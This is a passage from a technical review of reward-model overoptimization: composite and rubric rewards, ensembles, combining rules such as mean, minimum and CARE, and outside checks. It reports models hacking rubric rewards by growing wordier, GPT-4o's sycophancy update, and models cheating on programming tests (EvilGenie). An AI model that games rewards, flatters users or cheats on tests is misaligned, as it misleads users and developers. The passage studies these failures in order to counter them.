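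The most direct evidence that predictions for different objectives share a bias comes from ArmoRM, the multi-objective reward model that Yuan and colleagues used. Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained it to predict 19 ratings from eight datasets and found that most of the predictions were highly correlated with predicted verbosity (*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, 2024). All 19 predictions come from a single layer on top of one fixed network, so anything that network fails to capture is missing from all of them.

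A second network looks at the prompt and assigns each objective a weight of zero or more. Weights like these can't cancel a bias that all the objectives share, so the researchers first adjust each score:

adjusted score = score − λ × verbosity score

They choose a separate λ for each objective so that the adjusted score has no rank correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback. In the illustration, this would remove the length term from every score before the sum could multiply it. If the wordier responses in UltraFeedback are also better, however, the adjustment scores them too low. Like Huang and colleagues' length correction, it can also leave a correlation among responses to the same prompt, even though the correlation across the whole dataset is zero. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it was built from, but the researchers don't separate the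 effect of the verbosity adjustment from that of the prompt-dependent weights.

Some sets of objectives overlap less. *Boosting Virtual Agent Learning and Reasoning* (2025) describes a reward model that scores each step of a software agent on five dimensions, including helpfulness and coherence. No two dimensions correlated above 0.47. The researchers take this as a sign of independence, but 0.47 is a substantial correlation, and even a correlation near zero would not rule out a shared bias. Each dimension does seem to contribute something, since removing any one of them lowered performance on a test of Android tasks by 0.8% to 6.9%.

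Rewarding different objectives can also change outputs in opposite ways. In *Helping or Herding?*, rewarding summary quality made summaries longer, while rewarding factual accuracy made them shorter. Summing those two rewards might keep length fairly stable, as in the last rows of the first table.

### Stopping each reward at its useful limit

Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early and small language model, on dialogue in what they describe as the first study of overoptimization in composite rewards. One reward used METEOR, a measure based partly on shared words and synonyms, to score how well a reply's wording matched a reference reply. The other used a classifier that distinguishes, for example, asking from informing, to score whether the reply matched the reference's intent. They used an average of other automatic measures of wording and variety as a proxy for true quality.

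They call the score at which quality peaks the proxy point. They first found each reward's proxy point by training on that reward alone, with no KL penalty and five random seeds. They then fitted a surface to the data from all these runs to find a joint proxy point for each reward. The joint points differed from the ones found separately, apparently because the rewards are correlated.

When two scores are correlated, training on one alone moves the point where quality peaks. Suppose quality is −(a − 1)² − (b − 1)², where a and b are the two scores, so the best point is a = b = 1. If training on a alone also raises b by half as much, quality peaks at a = 1.2, because b is still rising toward its best value after a has passed its own. Training on b alone gives a peak at b = 1.2, so a developer who targets 1.2 for both scores will overshoot. If raising one score instead lowers the other by half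 as much, the separate peaks are at 0.4, and a developer who targets them will stop too early.

The researchers used the joint proxy points as targets for training. Their best method keeps the language model as close as possible to its starting point while holding each score at its target θ. It maximizes

−KL + ξ₁(score₁ − θ₁) + ξ₂(score₂ − θ₂)

and adjusts the weights ξ₁ and ξ₂ as training proceeds. A weight rises while its score is below target and falls when the score is above it. It can become negative, which pushes an excessive score back down.

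This method ended with higher quality than ordinary PPO, even though PPO used the best fixed weights from 10 trial runs, the same number of runs used to find the proxy points. It was also more stable when training lasted three times as long. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results, and the joint proxy points worked better than the separate ones. A variant that only required each score to reach its target did almost as well, but the intent score kept rising past its proxy point.

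Another variant searches for the targets during a single training run, which uses much less compute. Moskovitz and colleagues caution that their range of workable targets was small, so the search may have started near a good answer. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later applied the constrained method to a learned reward model, setting the target to the most conservative proxy point from several runs. It used only one reward, so it didn't test the method on a composite.

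All of these methods need some access to true quality. If the measure of quality favors long responses as much as the rewards do, the targets will be too high.

Targets also limit how far each score rises without controlling what raises it. In the illustration, the smallest change to the language model, measured by KL divergence, that raises a single score by one point adds 0.22 standard deviations of length and 0.75 of quality. The smallest change that raises four scores by one point each adds 0.75 standard deviations of length and only 0.62 of each quality. Added length raises all four scores at once, so a method that stays close to the starting model will rely heavily on length to reach several targets.

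### Training one network on both kinds of judgment

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, argue that ratings of separate attributes make a reward model harder to exploit. They reason that a language model can't get a high score by improving only one attribute if it has to do well on all of them.

The researchers first trained two separate reward models, one on ordinary preference pairs and one on HelpSteer2's five attributes, and combined their scores. When they used the combined score to train a 2-billion-parameter language model with PPO on unfamiliar prompts, the language model's gold score rose steadily. But with best-of-n, the pair did worse than the preference model alone, which the researchers attribute to the attribute model being weak.

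One proposed solution is a single network with two output layers, one for the preference score and one for the attributes, trained on both datasets together. With this network, gold scores kept rising under PPO and under best-of-n up to n = 405. The preference score alone worked about as well as the average of both outputs, so most of the benefit seems to come from what the shared network learns. On RewardBench, with the smaller of two datasets, joint training raised the preference output's accuracy from 64.2% to 71.0%. An ensemble of three models reached 65.2%.

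The researchers explain the result with a theorem. If the attribute ratings and the preference score are positively correlated overall, there are constants c and ε such that

average attribute score ≥ c × preference score − ε

A high preference score then guarantees a reasonably high attribute score. The researchers treat this as evidence of quality, but it also makes the attribute scores a weaker check, because under the theorem their average can't be very low even when the preference output badly overrates a response.

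Extra words also raise the averaged reward, because a higher verbosity rating in HelpSteer2 means a wordier response and the method apparently averages all five attributes with positive weights. If the gold model also gives longer responses higher scores, it will have scored some of the added length as quality. The case for joint training is also weaker with a stronger base model. With reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter network, the ordinary preference model showed no clear exploitation on unfamiliar prompts, though joint training still gave better results.

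### Rubrics with many criteria

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging answers to a particular prompt, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X." A language model, the judge, checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets. Even dozens of criteria may not work as independent objectives, because one model usually checks them all and most can favor the same kind of answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly treats the judge's score as the sum of true quality, noise and a joint bias term, which covers verbosity, sycophancy and an answer's claims about its own quality.

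Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how one-sided rubrics can be. In 500 medical rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% was on criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on such rubrics with GRPO and followed the same prompts through training:

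| | Criteria for what to include | Criteria for what to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weight | 90.2% | 8.6% |
| Met before training | 27.6% | 51.6% |
| Met after training | 42.5% | 49.6% |
| Correlation with length | 0.525 | −0.005 |

Responses grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Criteria for facts (0.47) and for safety disclaimers (0.42) both correlated with length, though they are supposed to measure different things. These rubrics had about 26 criteria each. If 26 criteria measured otherwise unrelated qualities, a correlation with length of only 0.2 in each would make length count as much as quality in the total score.

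The researchers then had three leading models judge the trained model's answers against the original model's. The judges chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but chose the original's on 78.4% without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

These results come from training with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, so they don't depend on the judge being careless. However, the instructions for the comparison without the rubric told the models to favor a short accurate answer over a long list with several mistakes, which may have made the preference for the original look stronger. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the criteria and length is only a correlation, and they did not test rubrics with more weight on what to avoid.

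A weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, added errors of its own. Early in training, all three leading models rejected 39% of the medical criteria that it had newly marked as met since the previous check. By the end, they all rejected 65%. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15 and 21%. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many such errors, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both judges. Both sometimes gave full credit for half of a two-part requirement or accepted a point that the answer only implied. A second judge may therefore be vulnerable to the same tricks, although the two judges may make these errors on different responses.

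*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests ignoring a random part of each rubric at each training step, with the same part ignored for every response to a prompt. Ignoring 30 to 50% of the criteria worked best. The reward on the full rubric stayed close to that of ordinary training, and a stronger judge scored the answers higher on unfamiliar tasks.

This probably works by making tricks aimed at individual criteria less reliable. It shouldn't do much to reduce a bias that every criterion shares. In the illustration, selecting on two of the four scores instead of all four shrinks the increase in length from 0.84 to 0.63, but reduces the gain in quality by the same proportion.

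Separate criteria make a shared bias easier to find if one of them measures it. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in experiments. They had three language models score responses on the criteria and rank the responses according to the constitution. They then fitted weights that predict each model's rankings from its scores.

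The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma 3 12B, so more sycophantic responses received higher rewards. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. Combining the three might cancel some of Gemma's bias, but a developer who used only Gemma would have unintentionally rewarded sycophancy.

Because the weight was visible, the researchers could replace it with a penalty. They trained each language model on the responses that scored highest under the new reward, then asked it to rate the same text twice, once after the user claimed to like it and once after the user claimed to dislike it. The gap between the two ratings shrank substantially for all three models, including on kinds of text absent from training.

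A restricted set of criteria can also keep a bias out. Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels to favor job recommendations that fit gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models learned the bias and passed it on to the language models. The rubric-based reward largely did not, because its discrimination criterion records whether men and women are treated differently but not which group benefits. This is good evidence that separate objectives can block a shared error when none of them can express it. But the experiments selected from a fixed set of responses, and reinforcement learning might still find behavior that the rubric omits.

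### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to ChatGPT shows how adding a reward can weaken an existing safeguard. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI trains its models on a weighted set of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

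OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable responses. The company believes the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Sycophancy evidently lowered one reward and raised the other, so the result depended on their weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sycophantic response loses 0.2 points on the primary reward and gains 0.5 on user ratings. If user ratings are multiplied by 0.3 and added to the primary reward, sycophancy lowers the total by 0.05 points. With a multiplier of 0.5, sycophancy raises the total by 0.05, so training favors flattery even though neither reward has become less accurate.

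The tests before release had some of the same bias. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and judged it partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that supplied the new reward. The results looked good, as did the company's automated evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users.

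OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment. It did not publish the weights or test the new reward in isolation. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

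## Whether disagreement or a better combining rule can catch a shared error

A combining rule that penalizes disagreement among reward models, or counts only the lowest score, can reject a response that just one model scores too highly. A response that they all score too highly is harder to reject, because its scores are high and close together, like those of a good response.

### Three responses and three rules

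Suppose three reward models score three responses to the same prompt. Response A is good. Response B is bad, but one model greatly overrates it. Response C is also bad, and all three models overrate it by about the same amount.

| | A (good) | B (fools one model) | C (fools all three) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 1.0, 0.9, 1.1 | 3.6, 0, 0 | 1.6, 1.5, 1.7 |
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0 | 1.50 |
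| Mean minus half the variance | 1.00 | −0.24 | 1.60 |

If only A and B are available, the mean selects B, while the minimum and the variance penalty select A. Once C is available, all three rules select C. A heavier penalty on disagreement would not change this, because each model scores C exactly 0.6 higher than A, so the two responses have the same variance.

Training can produce responses like C. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model against an ensemble of evaluators and tracked its accuracy on GSM8K. Accuracy improved at first, then declined while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The language model had learned patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted even though the solutions were wrong. Training against a single evaluator led to the same collapse, and the ensemble only made the reward curve smoother.

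### Why the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that this problem has no solution within the scores themselves. Each model's score is true quality q plus that model's error e. Take any quantity h that varies from response to response, add it to quality, and subtract it from every model's error:

score = q + e = (q + h) + (e − h)

Response C could have a quality of 1.6 with errors of 0, −0.1 and 0.1, or a quality of 0.1 with errors of 1.5, 1.4 and 1.6. Both cases produce scores of 1.6, 1.5 and 1.7, so anything calculated from the scores, including their disagreement, is also the same. To tell the cases apart, a developer needs outside evidence or an assumption about how quality and error behave.

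Disagreement measures only separate error. If J models share an error with variance S, and each also has a separate error with variance U, then

variance of the mean error = S + U/J

average disagreement = U(J − 1)/J

where disagreement is the variance of the J scores for a response. Consider two panels of five models, both with U = 0.5 and therefore an average disagreement of 0.4. If the first panel has no shared error, the variance of its mean error is 0.1. If the second has a shared error with S = 2, the variance is 2.1, or 21 times as large. A third panel with U = 2 and no shared error would disagree four times as much as either, but the variance of its mean error would be only 0.4.

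Disagreement is still a useful warning. On Kohli's main dataset, the nine judges' majority vote was right on 63.1% of the items where at least one judge dissented and on 90.9% of the 319 items where all nine agreed. But 9.1% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the judges' errors had been independent. A developer who had people check only the disputed items would have missed these 29 mistakes.

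Whether disagreement helps in choosing training data is less clear. Afrin and Shihab trained language models with DPO on the prompts where their judges disagreed most, and compared them with models trained on random prompts. A held-out judge scored the first group higher in all three pairs of runs, by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, but the 95% interval for the average difference is −0.023 to 0.069.

### One noisy reference and two

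A developer can estimate a shared error by subtracting a reference, which is an outside measure of quality, from each model's score. The result is e − η, where e is the model's error and η is the reference's error. Because η is the same for every model, it looks like an error they share. In a simulation with four models, the true variance of the mean error was 0.625, but a reference whose error had a variance of 1 raised the estimate to 1.63.

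Afrin and Shihab's solution is to measure the error against two references and multiply the results. For an error e in the models' mean score,

(e − η₁)(e − η₂) = e² − eη₁ − eη₂ + η₁η₂

If the references' errors are unrelated to each other and to the models' errors, the last three terms average to zero over many responses, leaving the average of e², which is the variance the developer wants. In the simulation, the two-reference estimate stayed at about 0.62 however noisy the references were.

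The method depends heavily on that assumption. If both references have exactly the same error as the models, the four terms cancel and the estimate is zero, no matter how large the error. Two more reward models trained on similar preferences are therefore poor references. The assumption also seems to have failed for the two held-out reward models whose rankings correlated at −0.21 on open-ended prompts. If both had measured the same quality with unrelated errors, the correlation should have been positive.

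Afrin and Shihab also turned the method into a certificate, a guaranteed limit on how much worse the selected response can be than the best one. They tested it on GSM8K, where one reference was an exact check of the answer and the other was a Llama-based reward model. They used two solutions to each of 80 problems, with scores and quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The median estimate of the error variance was 0.017, but the allowance for having only 80 pairs of solutions added 0.61. As a result, the guaranteed limit was 1 point, the largest gap possible on this scale, for all 855 combinations of panel, rule and search size. Reducing the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

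Even an exact variance would not show how the error is spread across responses. A variance of 0.017 could come from small errors in every response, or from one response in 60 being overrated by a full point. In the second case, a set of 32 responses would include at least one overrated response 42% of the time.

### Tests of combining rules

Afrin and Shihab compared six rules on 120 GSM8K problems, using five judges and 32 candidate solutions per problem. At least one candidate was correct on 44 of the problems.

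| Rule | Correct solutions selected |
|---|---|
| Best single judge, chosen beforehand | 9 |
| CARE | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean minus a disagreement penalty | 13 |
| Weights that minimize error variance | 13 |

None of the differences from the mean is statistically significant, but the rules differ by at most four problems, so the test could have missed a modest advantage for one of them. The rules differ more clearly in how much they overstate the quality of their selections. The best single judge overstated it by 0.104 more than the mean of all five judges did (95% interval 0.067 to 0.144). Of the other rules, only the variance-minimizing weights overstated it no more than the mean did.

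Kohli tested whether a better rule could make up for the judges' correlated errors, using three datasets of sentence pairs and RewardBench. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts:

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Weights based on accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
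| Weights based on error correlations | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

Dawid-Skene, a 1979 method, estimates each judge's pattern of mistakes from the votes alone. On AlphaNLI it closed 10.5% of the gap between the accuracy of majority vote and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Kohli's finding that established methods close at most 11% comes from this result. The two weighting methods had the advantage of learning from correct answers. Weights based on error correlations closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI, so Kohli considers them unstable.

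Kohli concludes that the problem is the correlated judges, not the combining rule. That is probably mostly right, but giving the best judge all the weight is also a combining rule, and it would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Identifying that judge requires correct answers, and choosing it after seeing the results overstates its performance. Still, some of the panel's loss evidently came from giving weaker judges an equal vote.

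Labels help more when the evaluators vary more in quality. Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined 33 reward models and judges and found that weighted combinations selected correct answers up to 11.2 percentage points more often than a plain average. They used labeled data to identify the best evaluators, so the gain came from outside evidence as well as from a better combining rule.

### Treating the strongest common factor as quality

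*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) replaces labels with an assumption about quality. It analyzes how the judges' scores vary together to separate links between particular judges from hidden factors that affect many judges at once. The simpler of its two versions treats the strongest factor as quality and the others as shared biases, then weights the judges by how closely they follow the quality factor. In one dataset of peer reviews, a factor that the method classed as a bias correlated with length at 0.49.

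The researchers tested CARE with 11 to 20 small and medium-sized judges. The simpler version had the lowest error on all six datasets of numerical ratings, averaging 17% less than the plain mean. Their headline 26.8% reduction is relative to majority vote on UltraFeedback. The reduction relative to the mean on that dataset was 9%.

The simpler version did worse than the mean on three of six classification and preference datasets, including one where its accuracy was 54.3%, against 63.4% for the mean. The second version, which looks for groups of judges whose remaining errors are independent, beat the mean on all six. On a set of summary comparisons, it reached 81.4%, against 68.3% for the mean.

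One experiment with CARE directly tested a shared error. Judges often accept an answer that consists only of a phrase such as "Thought process:" or a punctuation mark. The experiment used six such answers, and majority vote marked them correct 44 to 67% of the time. CARE always rejected two of the six, but still accepted the other four 37 to 50% of the time.

These results are better than those Kohli found for older methods, and they show that a reasonable assumption can partly replace outside evidence. But the assumption can fail if responses differ more in length than in quality. The strongest common factor may then be length, and the method will favor the judges with the largest length bias. Optimization could cause this failure by making the responses more alike in quality. When the assumption is in doubt, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the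 quality factor. They tested the method on fixed sets of responses, not on responses optimized against the combined score. In the best-of-32 test above, CARE did no better than the mean.

### Requiring every score to be good

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed a rule for composite rewards. For each objective, they choose a reference score that represents a good enough response, then replace the reward model's score r with

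log σ(r − reference score)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(r − reference score) is the probability that the response beats the reference on a given objective. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, and their product is the probability that the response beats the reference on every objective, provided the judgments on different objectives are independent given the prompt and response.

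Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has a 45% chance on helpfulness and a 99% chance on harmlessness. Their ordinary scores have the same sum. Under the new rule, the first response wins because it has an 81% chance of beating the reference on both, compared with 45% for the second. Applied to the three-response example with a reference score of 0, the rule gives A 0.39, B 0.24 and C 0.58. Like the minimum, it rejects B but still selects C.

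The rule may still limit how far training exploits a shared error, because it adds little reward for improving a response that already beats the reference. With a KL penalty of strength 1, raising a response's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes that response about 10 times as likely under ordinary scores, but only 1.01 times as likely under the new rule. Adding another list to a high-scoring answer therefore gains almost nothing, but the rule still rewards a list that lifts a bad answer above the reference.

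With single reward models, Wang and colleagues found that the new rule led to fewer lists and fewer answers that simply told users to consult a professional. When they combined helpfulness and harmlessness rewards, the rule beat the best of nine weighted sums under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Human judges would make the evidence for the combined rewards stronger, because the evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and may share some of the errors the rule was supposed to limit.

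### Why conservative rules mattered in one study and not another

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, optimizing the mean of the reward models' scores led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy, but optimizing the minimum or penalizing variance did not. In *Helping or Herding?*, the differences between rules were small. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was worse than the alternatives overall. Conservative rules did slightly better only on Reddit summaries with the smaller reward models.

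The kind of error probably explains much of the difference between the studies. The first study's noise came from random label flips, which tend to cause errors that the models don't share, and conservative rules are good at rejecting those. The second study used human preferences for two of its three tasks. People's mistakes tend to follow patterns that all the models can learn, and when they do, no rule can detect the mistakes from the scores.

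The first study also searched through up to 12,500 responses instead of 64. Suppose that each of five models, independently, overrates one response in 10,000 so much that the response wins under the mean. A search through 64 responses would include such a response only about 3% of the time, while a search through 12,500 almost certainly would. But when the labels were clean, the mean did not overoptimize in the first study even at 12,500 responses. Conservative rules are therefore most worth trying when the labels are noisy and the search is large.

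They also require comparable scores. *Helping or Herding?* addresses this during training by adding a small penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each comparison, which keeps the scores centered near zero.

### What outside evidence can do

A program that checks answers is the best reference where one exists, since it ignores style and takes little compute. It can also show how good other references are. On GSM8K problems with at least one correct candidate, Afrin and Shihab's two held-out reward models ranked a correct one first 73% and 66% of the time. But a checker is uninformative if every response fails, as happened on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where their small language model solved none.

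*EvilGenie* (2025) tested whether language models cheat on programming problems, using extra tests hidden from the models to detect it. On clearly specified problems, cheating programs almost never passed all the hidden tests, and the false alarms were honest programs that failed exactly one hidden test. Some cheating programs failed even the visible tests, so checking only programs that pass those would miss them. The researchers reviewed by hand only the programs that at least one detector had flagged, so their results would omit any cheating that every detector missed. Hidden tests also take work to write, and they are useful only while they stay hidden, because a checker can itself become a target.

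For open-ended responses, the usual alternative is fresh human judgment, which is slow and noisy. If two people agree on 70% of comparisons because each is right 82% of the time, a true 10-point change in a win rate looks like about 6 points. A developer then needs about 250 comparisons for the change to equal two standard errors, compared with 100 if the raters were perfect. AI judges can replace only some of this work. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, correcting its bias can at most halve the number of correct labels needed.

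Adding raters reduces random mistakes but not mistakes the raters share. If raters prefer confident or flattering answers, and the reward models learned that preference from similar people, new ratings will repeat the error. For factual questions, giving raters sources and time to check them helps, but it makes each judgment more expensive.

Developers can also examine the outputs that optimization produces. A fixed test set contains none of these outputs, and its results can be the same whether or not a correction works, as Lamparth and colleagues proved. The checks can be simple. In *Helping or Herding?*, a text-matching rule was enough to reveal the spread of lists. Producing the outputs can take much more computation than checking them. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on A100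 processors.

A change in the outputs isn't necessarily an error, so someone still has to judge whether the lists are an improvement. Counting a feature also requires suspecting it first. Wang and colleagues partly avoided this by using software to group heavily optimized responses by topic. The dominant topic's most frequent words included "therapist", "doctor" and "lawyer", which is how they identified the habit of referring users to professionals. This kind of grouping finds common habits, but it would be much less likely to find an error that appears in few responses or takes a different form each time, such as a confident factual mistake.
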